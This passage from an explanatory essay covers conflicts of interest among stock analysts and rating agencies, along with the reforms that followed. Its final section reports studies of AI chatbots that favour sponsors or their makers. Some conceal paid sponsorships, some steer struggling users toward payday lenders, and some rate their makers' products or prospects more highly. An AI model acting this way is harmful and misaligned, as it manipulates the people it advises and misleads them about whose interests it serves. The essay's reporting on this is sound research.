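| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders behaved as if every recommendation were one grade too high, while small traders took recommendations literally. When the analyst was affiliated, large traders responded even less to "buy" and "strong buy", but small traders responded as they did to unaffiliated analysts.

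Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated. That would not explain why they took recommendations in general at face value, since more than 95% were "hold" or better and anyone who followed them could have noticed. Small traders could also have looked for firms that never underwrote securities, which were fairly easy to identify. A portfolio of those firms' "buys" and "strong buys" did only 0.2% worse than expected over a year, while affiliated analysts' picks did 18.2% worse. Yet small traders seem to have responded less to the firms that never underwrote than to others, although the evidence is weak.

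The 18.2% exaggerates the cost of the bias, because companies that have recently sold shares tend to do badly whoever recommends them. Among such companies, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5% over a year, following unaffiliated analysts returned 13.8%, and buying all the shares returned 15.8%. The researchers also found that, among trades made just after recommendations, large ones earned 4 to 5 percentage points a year more per dollar than small ones.

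These results are compatible with Agrawal and Chen's. If institutions set share prices, they can allow for the bias on average while individuals still buy too many of the wrong shares. Agrawal and Chen say they cannot rule out naive behaviour by some investors.

Small traders became more careful after the scandals. From May 2002, the month of Merrill Lynch's settlement with New York, they began to sell on "hold" recommendations and to buy when independent firms said "buy". The change could also reflect the falling market and the new rules on research introduced at about the same time. But the conflict had been public knowledge for years, and small traders seem to have acted on it only after newspapers printed what Blodget had written in private.

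### Did buyers of AAA tranches demand more?

Buyers who spotted a lenient AAA rating should have demanded a higher yield. Griffin and Tang tested this on the CDOs they had used to compare one agency's ratings and surveillance departments. They found no sign that AAA yields at issuance were higher for deals that the surveillance analysts soon judged riskier.

Investors could not have seen the surveillance figures when they bought, but they could have studied the assets. Apparently they did not do so well enough to tell the lenient deals from the others. The test covers the assumptions but not the larger adjustments that committees made to the model's results. AAA securities backed by pools of debt usually yielded more than AAA company bonds, so investors drew some distinction between the two, even if they missed differences among the CDOs.

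Some buyers may also have had little reason to care whether ratings were inflated. Suppose an insurer must hold $0.40 of its own capital for every $100 of AAA bonds and $1.30 for every $100 of BBB bonds, and suspects that a certain AAA tranche is really a BBB risk. If the tranche yields slightly more than other AAA bonds, the insurer earns extra income and still holds only $0.40. A BBB rating would more than triple the capital it needs. Similarly, a fund manager whose clients allow only AAA bonds can buy the tranche only if it is rated AAA. If enough buyers think this way, yields will be low whether or not anyone believes the rating, so we cannot tell from yields whether investors missed the leniency or did not mind it.

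### An experiment with jars of coins

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to make the expert disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Cain describes their experiment in detail in a doctoral dissertation of the same title.

The 147 participants, all students, were either advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator. The estimators then saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and guessed its value. An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a guess further off, and nothing for a guess off by more than $5.

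The experimenters paid one group of advisers on the same scale as the estimators, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. They paid the other two groups more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In one of these groups, the estimator could read in large bold type under the suggestion that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. In the other, the estimator learned nothing about the adviser's pay. Advisers also recorded their own best estimate of each jar's value and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

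| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

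Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, although their private estimates hardly changed. Estimators became more sceptical, but the average gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators' pay fell by about a fifth, while advisers' pay rose. The increase in exaggeration was statistically significant, but the changes in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold.

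The students tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average. This complicates the result, because a moderately inflated suggestion was often closer to the truth than an honest one. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied more and the typical error was larger.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, or they may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once listeners have been warned.

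### Does the result hold up?

A second experiment in the dissertation used 261 participants and four real houses that had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and the advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. They suggested about $204,500 on average when the experimenters paid them for accuracy, $236,137 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

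It is less certain that disclosure harms listeners than that it leads advisers to exaggerate. According to FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, Sunita Sah successfully replicated the 2011 study in 2019. But like the original researchers, Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate.

Other experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting. *Disclosing conflicts of interest* (Koch and Schmidt, 2010) reproduced the increase in bias from disclosure, then found that it shrank or reversed as advisers gained experience and had a reputation to protect. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look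 after themselves. Disclosure could therefore reduce or increase a stock analyst's bias, depending on which norm the bank encourages.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure looks most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain has a stake in the original result, but the objection fits finance, where a biased analyst may be sincere. Listeners may also find it awkward to act on their doubts. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that disclosure could reduce trust in the advice but increase the pressure to follow it, because listeners felt obliged to help the adviser earn the disclosed payment.

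### When disclosure helps

Knowing that advice is biased, or even in which direction, may not be enough to correct for it, because a listener also needs to know how large the bias is. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Cain and Moore told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, and told others that it was random. The students' answers shifted toward the suggestion whatever they were told, though a sample this small could have missed a modest effect of the warnings.

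Knowing the average bias helps, but it still leaves some uncertainty if advisers differ. In the coin experiment, the advisers' inflation of their private estimates had a standard deviation of $4.10 without disclosure and $6.35 with it. Suppose a listener knows the average inflation exactly, subtracts it, and combines the result with an independent guess of their own. The most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

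weight on advice = o² ÷ (o² + a²)

Here o is the standard deviation of the errors in the listener's own guess and a is that of the inflation. If o is $5, and the advisers' private estimates are accurate, the results are:

| | Weight on advice | Typical error using the advice alone | Typical error using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict not disclosed | 60% | $4.10 | $3.17 |
| Conflict disclosed | 38% | $6.35 | $3.93 |

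Even this ideal listener does worse after disclosure, because the advice has become less consistent. But another source of information removes most of the damage, which is why large traders with their own research could cope with biased analysts better than individuals could. The other source doesn't necessarily make the biased expert more honest. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts' recommendations were further above the average when more analysts covered the same share, although widely covered shares may differ in other ways.

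Anyone could learn that issuers paid for ratings, but buyers of CDOs did not know how large the resulting bias was. Moody's, for example, did not tell the market how far it had loosened its Aaa limit. Buyers had no good alternative either, because issuers also paid S&P, the obvious source of a second opinion.

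## What did the reforms change?

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. American regulators also tried to remove some of the conflict in stock research, through a settlement with twelve investment banks. Ten of them, including Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney, settled in April 2003, neither admitting nor denying the allegations. They paid about $1.39 billion, including $400 million from Salomon, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners followed in August 2004, paying $87.5 million and $12.5 million, according to *Deutsche Bank Securities Inc. and Thomas Weisel Partners LLC Settle Enforcement Actions* (2004), from NASAA, the association of state securities regulators.

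### What the banks agreed to

The banks could no longer base an analyst's pay on investment banking revenue, directly or indirectly. Bankers could have no say in analysts' evaluations, the research budget or which companies analysts covered. Research and banking staff had to work in separate offices and could communicate only in specified circumstances. Analysts could not help pitch for deals or market them to investors.

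For five years, each bank also had to give its customers research from at least three independent firms. An outside consultant chose the research, and the banks paid $432.5 million for it. The banks had to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets too, so that customers could check them.

Weaker rules applied to the whole industry. According to *Securities Research* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the SEC approved Rule 2711 in May 2002. The rule, from the brokers' self-regulatory body NASD (FINRA's predecessor), barred bankers from supervising analysts and barred firms from promising favourable research to win business or basing analysts' pay on specific banking deals. Every research report had to show what percentages of the firm's ratings were buys, holds and sells. From 2003 the SEC also required analysts to certify that their reports reflected their own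 views, so an analyst who publicly recommended a share while privately calling it junk would be signing a false statement.

### Fewer "buys"

Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, studied how the mix of ratings changed between 1996 and June 2003. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004) gives the percentages of buys and sells, and the holds are the remainder:

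| | Buy | Hold | Sell | Information in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak, around 2000 | 74% | 24% | 2% | 58% |
| Mid-2002 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 74% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 41% | 14% | 84% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 41% | 17% | 85% |

The last column is a calculation for an ideal case. Suppose analysts rank all shares correctly from worst to best, then call the top stretch "buy", the middle "hold" and the bottom "sell". If b, h and s are the shares of each label, the labels capture this fraction of the variance in the rankings:

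information = 1 − (b³ + h³ + s³)

A more even mix should therefore tell investors more, even if the analysts are no more skilled.

Almost half of the fall in "buys" came in the second half of 2002, when firms had to start publishing their percentages. Barber and colleagues concluded that this rule was at least partly responsible. But share prices had been falling since 2000, and regulators were investigating the banks during the same six months. The settlement cannot have started the decline, because regulators announced it in principle only in December 2002. The ten banks that settled in 2003 had nearly the same percentage of "buys" as other brokers over the whole period.

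The published percentages were useful to investors. Shares upgraded to "buy" by brokers with the lowest percentage of "buy" ratings outperformed those upgraded by brokers with the highest by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations from before and after September 2002. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. However, recommendations overall became less informative, which would not be expected from the table.

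One reason may be that many brokers replaced their five-grade scales with three grades. If the 74% of "buys" at the peak had been 37% "strong buy" and 37% "buy", the old labels would have captured 88% of the variance, slightly more than the 85% in June 2003. Brokers rated weak shares more honestly on the new scale but could no longer distinguish the best shares from the good ones. Analysts may also have had less to say. Other studies disagree about the overall effect. GAO reviewed four studies of how strongly investors reacted to recommendations. Three found the reaction weaker or unchanged after the reforms, and one found it stronger.

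### Did analysts still favour clients?

A bank can issue fewer "buy" recommendations and still favour its clients. If it covers 100 companies, 20 of them clients, and rates 42 of the 100 a "buy", it will publish a figure of 42% whether those 42 include eight of its clients or all 20.

Kadan and colleagues found that after the reforms, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. An underwriter's analysts might therefore still rate a client "hold" when other analysts rated it "sell".

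Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, used the fact that the settlement covered only twelve banks, while rules like 2711 covered all banks. For each recommendation from 1998 to 2009, they measured the difference from the median recommendation for the same share. They compared affiliated with unaffiliated analysts, before and after the settlement, at the twelve banks and elsewhere. Analysts counted as affiliated if their bank had underwritten the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger.

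Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were biased both at the twelve banks that settled and at other banks. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks but remained strong at the others. If clients had been getting ratings 0.3 of a grade above the median (an invented figure), an 81% fall would reduce that gap to less than 0.06.

The bias that remained at the twelve banks came only from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. At the other banks, both newly hired and existing analysts were biased. Larocque (2017), summarising the study, suggests that the twelve banks changed their culture, hiring or training.

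Corwin and colleagues concluded that the industry-wide rules had been largely ineffective at the other large banks. It is harder to say which part of the settlement worked. The twelve banks accepted a firewall and new pay rules, but they also paid large sums, received bad publicity and took on independent monitors. Corwin and colleagues attribute the improvement to a higher expected cost of biased research, which any of these could have caused.

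Regulators relied more on their own inspections, which are weak evidence that the reforms worked. FINRA and its predecessors found deficiencies in 36% of examinations covering the research rules in 2005 (79 of 221) and in 35% in 2010 (23 of 65). GAO describes most of the deficiencies as minor, though one bank's firewall failed to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers for nearly nine months.

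Some of the old incentives also survived. GAO interviewees noted that an analyst's pay can still depend on the firm's overall profits, which include its banking profits. Analysts who cover banks have another reason for bias, because those banks may one day employ them. Serafeim and Wu (2017) found that these analysts' first earnings forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for a possible future employer, while their last was relatively pessimistic, which gives the bank an easier target to beat. The pattern was stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation.

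### What was lost

The reforms also made research less valuable to the banks that paid for it. If analysts cannot help win deals, trading commissions have to cover more of their salaries, and commissions on small companies' shares are low. SEC commissioner Uyeda said in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that it was "not a coincidence" that banks had published much less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. In 2022 an average of two firms covered each small listed company, compared with nine for each large one, according to Free Writings' *2022 Advocate for Small Business Capital Formation Report Presents Interesting Data* (2022).

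These figures don't show that the settlement caused the loss of coverage. The settlement applied to twelve firms, and small companies attract fewer analysts whatever the rules. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, attributes the decline to "a variety of factors", and Uyeda also blames European rules on paying for research. If the settlement caused part of the decline, some of the lost coverage probably existed to please clients, and investors would miss it less.

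The twelve banks also lost some of their best analysts. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact*, based on a doctoral dissertation, links these departures to a loss of underwriting business. Ljungqvist and colleagues had found that favourable recommendations did not win deals, but a respected analyst may attract companies even without praising them.

Retail investors may have gained least from the reforms. A study described in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* found that analysts' top picks improved for institutions after the settlement, but retail investors did not benefit.

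### The end of the settlement

The settlement was written in the expectation that permanent rules would replace it. A court removed some of the overlapping provisions in 2010. In 2012 GAO recommended that the SEC assess whether to extend the remaining provisions to every firm. In 2015 FINRA instead replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241, which requires firms to keep analysts independent of bankers but gives them more choice about how to do it.

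The surviving banks asked the court in June and December 2025 to end their remaining obligations under the settlement. The SEC (2025) consented on December 5, citing Rule 2241 and the settlement's provision for its own replacement, and the court approved.

The main practical change concerns contact between bankers and analysts. The settlement banned direct communication between them, with narrow exceptions that often required a lawyer or compliance officer to be present. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, lists harmless contacts that the banks said the ban prevented, such as a banker asking for the dial-in details of a public research call. Under Rule 2241, firms may allow direct communication if they manage the conflict of interest. Bankers still may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business.

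Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* later that month. According to Cook's *Time to Move On*, Levitt considered the remaining rules inadequate and particularly defended the chaperone requirement. Cook replied that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 other firms and that regulators had brought their research cases under their own rules, not under the settlement. He also cited a proposed share offering for which analysts at firms inside and outside the settlement had improperly solicited business. FINRA had punished both groups. According to Lofchie's *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, two SEC directors made a similar case in a joint statement.

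The SEC had a good argument for treating all firms alike, but it could have extended the ban to everyone. The lack of cases under the settlement does not show that its terms were redundant, since a ban that worked would also produce few cases. Corwin and colleagues' results suggest that banks under the general rules kept favouring clients for years, although their data end in 2009 and so test Rule 2711, not Rule 2241. Researchers can now check whether analysts at the surviving banks become more generous to clients without the ban.

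FINRA may loosen the rules further. According to its published agenda, it held a roundtable on research in January 2026 and plans to "streamline rules consistent with applicable statutes", with the next steps due in the last quarter of 2026 or later. The FINRA (2026) progress report describes the roundtable as a discussion with member firms, the brokers that FINRA regulates. Lofchie, a lawyer who welcomed the end of the settlement, would also cut back the rules on analysts' pay and on banks' freedom to choose which companies to cover. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits how far FINRA can go, because it requires rules on analysts' conflicts of interest.

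### Rating agencies after 2010

Congress tightened the rules for rating agencies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC adopted many of the detailed rules in August 2014. People who help sell an agency's services may no longer help determine its ratings. If an analyst leaves to work for an issuer, the agency must review the analyst's recent ratings of that issuer for signs of influence. Agencies must also publish their default records in a standard form and announce material changes to their methods and any significant errors. Moody's did not disclose that it had loosened its Aaa limit, which would break these rules today.

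Congress also tried to make agencies easier to sue. An investor suing for fraud can now rely on facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. Under the older cases, an agency that never looked at the evidence was harder to sue for fraud than one that had looked at it and lied.

A second change to liability had little effect. Dodd-Frank abolished an old SEC rule that had exempted agencies from the liability that accountants and other experts face for opinions in a prospectus. The large agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings in prospectuses, and sales of publicly registered asset-backed bonds stalled. Within days the SEC's staff told issuers they could leave the ratings out, and later extended this permission indefinitely.

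In its 2017 settlement, Moody's also agreed to keep analysts out of commercial discussions and commercial staff out of rating methods, to have separate groups develop and review those methods, and to stop basing specified employees' pay on the company's financial results. Its chief executive had to certify compliance for at least five years. According to the Justice Department, Moody's had previously left its managing directors to resolve the "dilemma" between keeping ratings sound and winning business from issuers.

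| What the remedy acts on | Stock research | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No pay for analysts from banking revenue | No pay linked to company results for specified Moody's staff; issuers still pay the agency |
| Contact between staff | Firewall at twelve banks until 2025; information barriers at other firms | Sales staff may not help determine ratings |
| Choice of expert | Twelve banks had to supply independent research for five years | The issuer still chooses |
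| Published method and record | Percentages of buys, holds and sells; past ratings at the twelve banks | Methods, changes, errors and default rates |
| Liability | Analysts certify that they believe their reports | Easier fraud suits over careless ratings |

Dodd-Frank increased rating agencies' liability, but this did not clearly produce better ratings. In a 2015 study, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared company bond ratings before and after the law. Afterward, the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being strict with everyone, which reduces ratings inflation but does not help investors tell good bonds from bad.

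It is also hard to test whether payment still makes company ratings too generous. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) uses loans whose interest rate rises after a downgrade. It measures the conflict by how much extra interest the client would owe, and examines whether this amount affects the agency's decision to downgrade. But companies choose these loans, and some choose them because they privately know their prospects are good, so an agency that is slow to downgrade such a company may be judging it correctly.

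### Who should choose the rater?

The reforms left the issuer-pays system in place, although the Senate had voted to change how it worked. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker, by 64 votes to 35. Issuers would still pay, but a board would choose the agency that gave a pooled security its first rating. House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with an instruction to the SEC to study the idea and act on it if appropriate. In 2012 the SEC's staff recommended a public discussion, which was held in 2013, but the SEC has never adopted the plan.

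Assigning agencies to issuers would remove the gain from shopping. In the earlier example of two honest agencies, picking one at random would cut the average inflation of the AAA share from 2.8 percentage points to zero. Agencies would also gain less from catering, because issuers could no longer respond to a strict rating by going to a rival.

But if a board assigns work at random, agencies have little reason to rate accurately. A board could instead send more work to the most accurate agencies, but it would have to measure accuracy. Ratings of mortgage securities looked accurate until 2007, so during the boom it might have sent more work to the most lenient agencies. Critics also worried that investors would treat a rating as an official endorsement if a government-backed board had chosen the agency.

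The SEC had already tried a milder remedy. Since 2010, banks that arrange pooled securities have had to give other agencies access to the information they send to the agency they hire, so that those agencies can publish unsolicited ratings. Agencies have rarely done so, because nobody pays them for the work.

### Ratings that few people see

Dodd-Frank told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but state insurance regulators still use them to set insurers' capital requirements. Insurers have meanwhile bought more private debt, which often carries a private rating that only the issuer and the investors in the deal can see.

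Private ratings weaken most of the remedies in the table. Outsiders cannot compare the rating with another agency's, and default statistics for small agencies may cover too few deals to reveal a bias. The insurer may also want a high rating so that it can hold less capital, as with AAA tranches before 2008. If the debt then fails, the insurer's policyholders and the state schemes that protect them, neither of which chose the agency, may bear part of the loss.

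Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, assess some of these investments themselves. They have found private ratings more than two notches higher than their own grades on average. The staff's grades may be too strict, and the gap may be smaller for private debt in general, because insurers probably seek private ratings mostly where they expect them to help. Since the start of 2026, the staff have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three notches or more. An agency that consistently rated debt two notches too high would stay below that threshold.

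## Do AI advisers lean toward their makers or their makers' customers?

An AI adviser's answers are even less visible than private credit ratings, since usually only the person who asked sees them. The adviser is typically a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that its maker trains on huge amounts of text and then on people's feedback. The maker can gain from the advice in several ways. Users ask which AI product to buy, and the maker sells one. Advertisers will pay to reach people who are deciding what to buy. The maker's investors profit if the public is optimistic about AI, and the maker has an interest in how voters judge proposed AI laws.

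An AI adviser can come to favour its maker or its maker's customers in three ways. The lean may be unintended, if the model picked it up from training text or feedback and nobody at the company wanted it. It may be instructed, if the company that deploys the model (often not its maker) tells it to favour certain products, usually in a system prompt that users do not see. Or it may be hidden, if the maker deliberately trained the model to favour something and told no one. A company can quickly delete an instruction, but it may not know that an unintended lean exists.

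### Models told about a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested leans that come from instructions by having 23 models act as a travel website's booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour the site's sponsoring airlines but did not order it to. When the user asked for a flight, the model could offer two with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The researchers drew the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's opinion of a particular airline could not explain the results. Researchers studying rating agencies could not assign paying clients at random in this way.

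Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user had already chosen a flight on an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored one anyway. These are the results for four leading models, averaged over richer and poorer users:

| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
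|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Raised a sponsored flight when the user had chosen another | 100% | 88% | 80% | 74% |
| If so, described it more favourably | 96% | 36% | 19% | 2% |
| If so, did not make the sponsorship clear | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |

The 74% for Claude is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues also give figures of 28% to 50% for the same behaviour. Claude was the least likely of the four models to promote the sponsor's flight, but when it mentioned one, it almost never made clear that the airline was paying. Grok was the most likely to promote the sponsor's flight and the most open about the sponsorship. The researchers found that no model made false statements about either flight, so checking only for false statements would not have revealed a problem.

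In a further test, a user asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve itself. Gemini 3 Pro also promoted a sponsored study service 31% of the time, while the GPT models did not. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for help, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short loans at very high interest. GPT-5.1 recommended one 71% of the time.

It is reasonable to defend a model that mentions a sponsor as doing its job, just as a shop assistant recommends what the shop wants to sell. That defence doesn't cover hiding the sponsorship or sending a struggling person to a payday lender. Obedience also doesn't explain all of the behaviour, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the researchers told them to act only in the customer's interest. The study shows that many models would follow prompts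 that favour a sponsor, but not how often companies write such prompts.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, and found that the size of the commission hardly mattered. With GPT-3.5, raising it from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by a few percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. Rating agencies had more reason to please clients who brought them more business, but this model seems to have responded to the instruction and to what the user could afford.

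They then added a sentence of at most thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) to the user's request, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

The table may not explain much of the drop, because the same sentence told the model to choose by price. Another version, which asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table, cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. Choosing by price works for two similar flights, but a user who wants advice on a pension or a medical treatment may not know which criterion to give. The user must also suspect a problem to use this remedy. Maier and colleagues say that it does not help borrowers in distress. The ten models promoted payday loans to these borrowers in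 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

The 46.9% also depends on which model classifies the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three other models classify the same replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% and 71%. The rate fell by about the same amount after the extra sentence, whichever model did the classifying.

### Models left to themselves

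The other main studies tested the models' default behaviour, with no sponsor. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI companies for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with the companies' scores on performance tests. On average, the models placed their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, equivalent to one place higher in one ranking out of five. OpenAI's models did this most.

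Test scores leave out price, reliability and ease of use, so the rankings could reflect real strengths that the scores miss. But the three makers' models each favoured a different company, so they can't all be right. A better defence is that a model may have seen more text about its own maker's products and so may have learned most about their strengths. The comparison with test scores does not rule this out, although it would still be a bias from the user's point of view.

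*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for bias without needing an outside standard, by changing only a company's name. In one test, a user considering investing in a named AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

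A model could reasonably have read this as a question about the named company's prospects, and some answers did single the company out. Another test avoided this problem by having the user pass on a sceptical tweet that tagged an AI company, then ask whether any company would reach human-level AI with today's kind of model. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more optimistic answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

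The third test shows how a model's answers can lean toward its maker even when each one is defensible. The user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for research papers on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a 2001 paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant to both decisions, so a reply could reasonably include it or leave it out. Fable 5 also mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of replies about an Anthropic offer, while most other models did so less than 1% of the time.

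Betley and colleagues also asked two coding assistants to choose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the researchers labelled them at random with the names of four models. An unbiased judge would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's assistant picked answers labelled Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 26% of the time. OpenAI's assistant favoured GPT-4o on everyday questions but not on proofs. Both assistants became unbiased when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers.

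The differences between companies are somewhat uncertain because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than other companies' models.

An earlier study, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), found that models associated good words with the maker of whichever model they were told they were. When the researchers told them they were "Kingo", an invented model, they preferred its invented maker. No company could have trained its model to favour a firm that did not exist, so at least some self-preference seems to be unintended. But preferences in word associations may not carry over to advice, as the neutral GPT models suggest.

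AI advisers can also favor advertisers without their makers intending it. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to recommend skincare products with identical specifications, and the models chose well-known brands every time. A competitor's customer rating less than a tenth of a star higher was enough to erase this advantage, so the preference mattered only when products were nearly tied.

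### Optimism about AI

All AI companies gain when people are enthusiastic about AI, and comparing their models with one another cannot reveal a lean they all share. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for a lean toward AI. They asked the models for the top five options in investment, study, careers and start-ups, without mentioning AI. An AI option appeared in 75% of the lists, usually first. It appeared in nearly all the lists on study and start-ups, but in only 41% of those on investment.

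This does not establish bias, as the researchers say, because nobody knows how often AI should appear on such a list. The questions also asked for the best options "right now", which encourages fashionable answers. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore had the models estimate salaries for 2,004 real American jobs, half of them in AI and matched to the other half by occupation, state, industry and level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

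They also swapped the titles within matched pairs of jobs and kept every other detail the same. Giving a job the AI title raised the models' pay estimate by 10.2%, although official pay figures were only 2.7% higher for the AI jobs.

The official figures are a weak benchmark, however. They are prevailing wages, which employers report when they want to hire foreign workers. A prevailing wage is the going rate for an occupation in an area and sets a floor for the salary. An AI job and another job in the same occupation, area and grade will have nearly the same floor even if the AI job pays much more, so the models may have been right about actual salaries.

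A test on education does not have this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates 608 university programmes had awarded in a year. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28% more than those for similar computing programmes. Among programmes with a record from the year before, the gap was 15%.

All 11 models leaned toward AI in both the salary and education tests. The models came from competing companies in several countries, which suggests their lean has a common source, such as enthusiastic articles about AI in their training text. But a shared commercial interest would produce the same pattern, and the study doesn't show which is responsible.

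The newest models in these studies are from mid-2026. None of the studies covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and none tested advice about AI regulation.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules forbid the kind of lean that Betley and colleagues found. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does for users, but may not turn it against those users. Claude's lean toward Anthropic therefore looks like a failure of training rather than company policy, unless the published rules are insincere.

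When OpenAI began to sell advertising, it also promised to label ads clearly, to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and to keep its Plus, Pro and business plans free of them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The American trial began on February 9, 2026, and OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeats that answers "remain independent and unbiased". By October 21 the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google began putting ads in its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers earlier, in May 2025.

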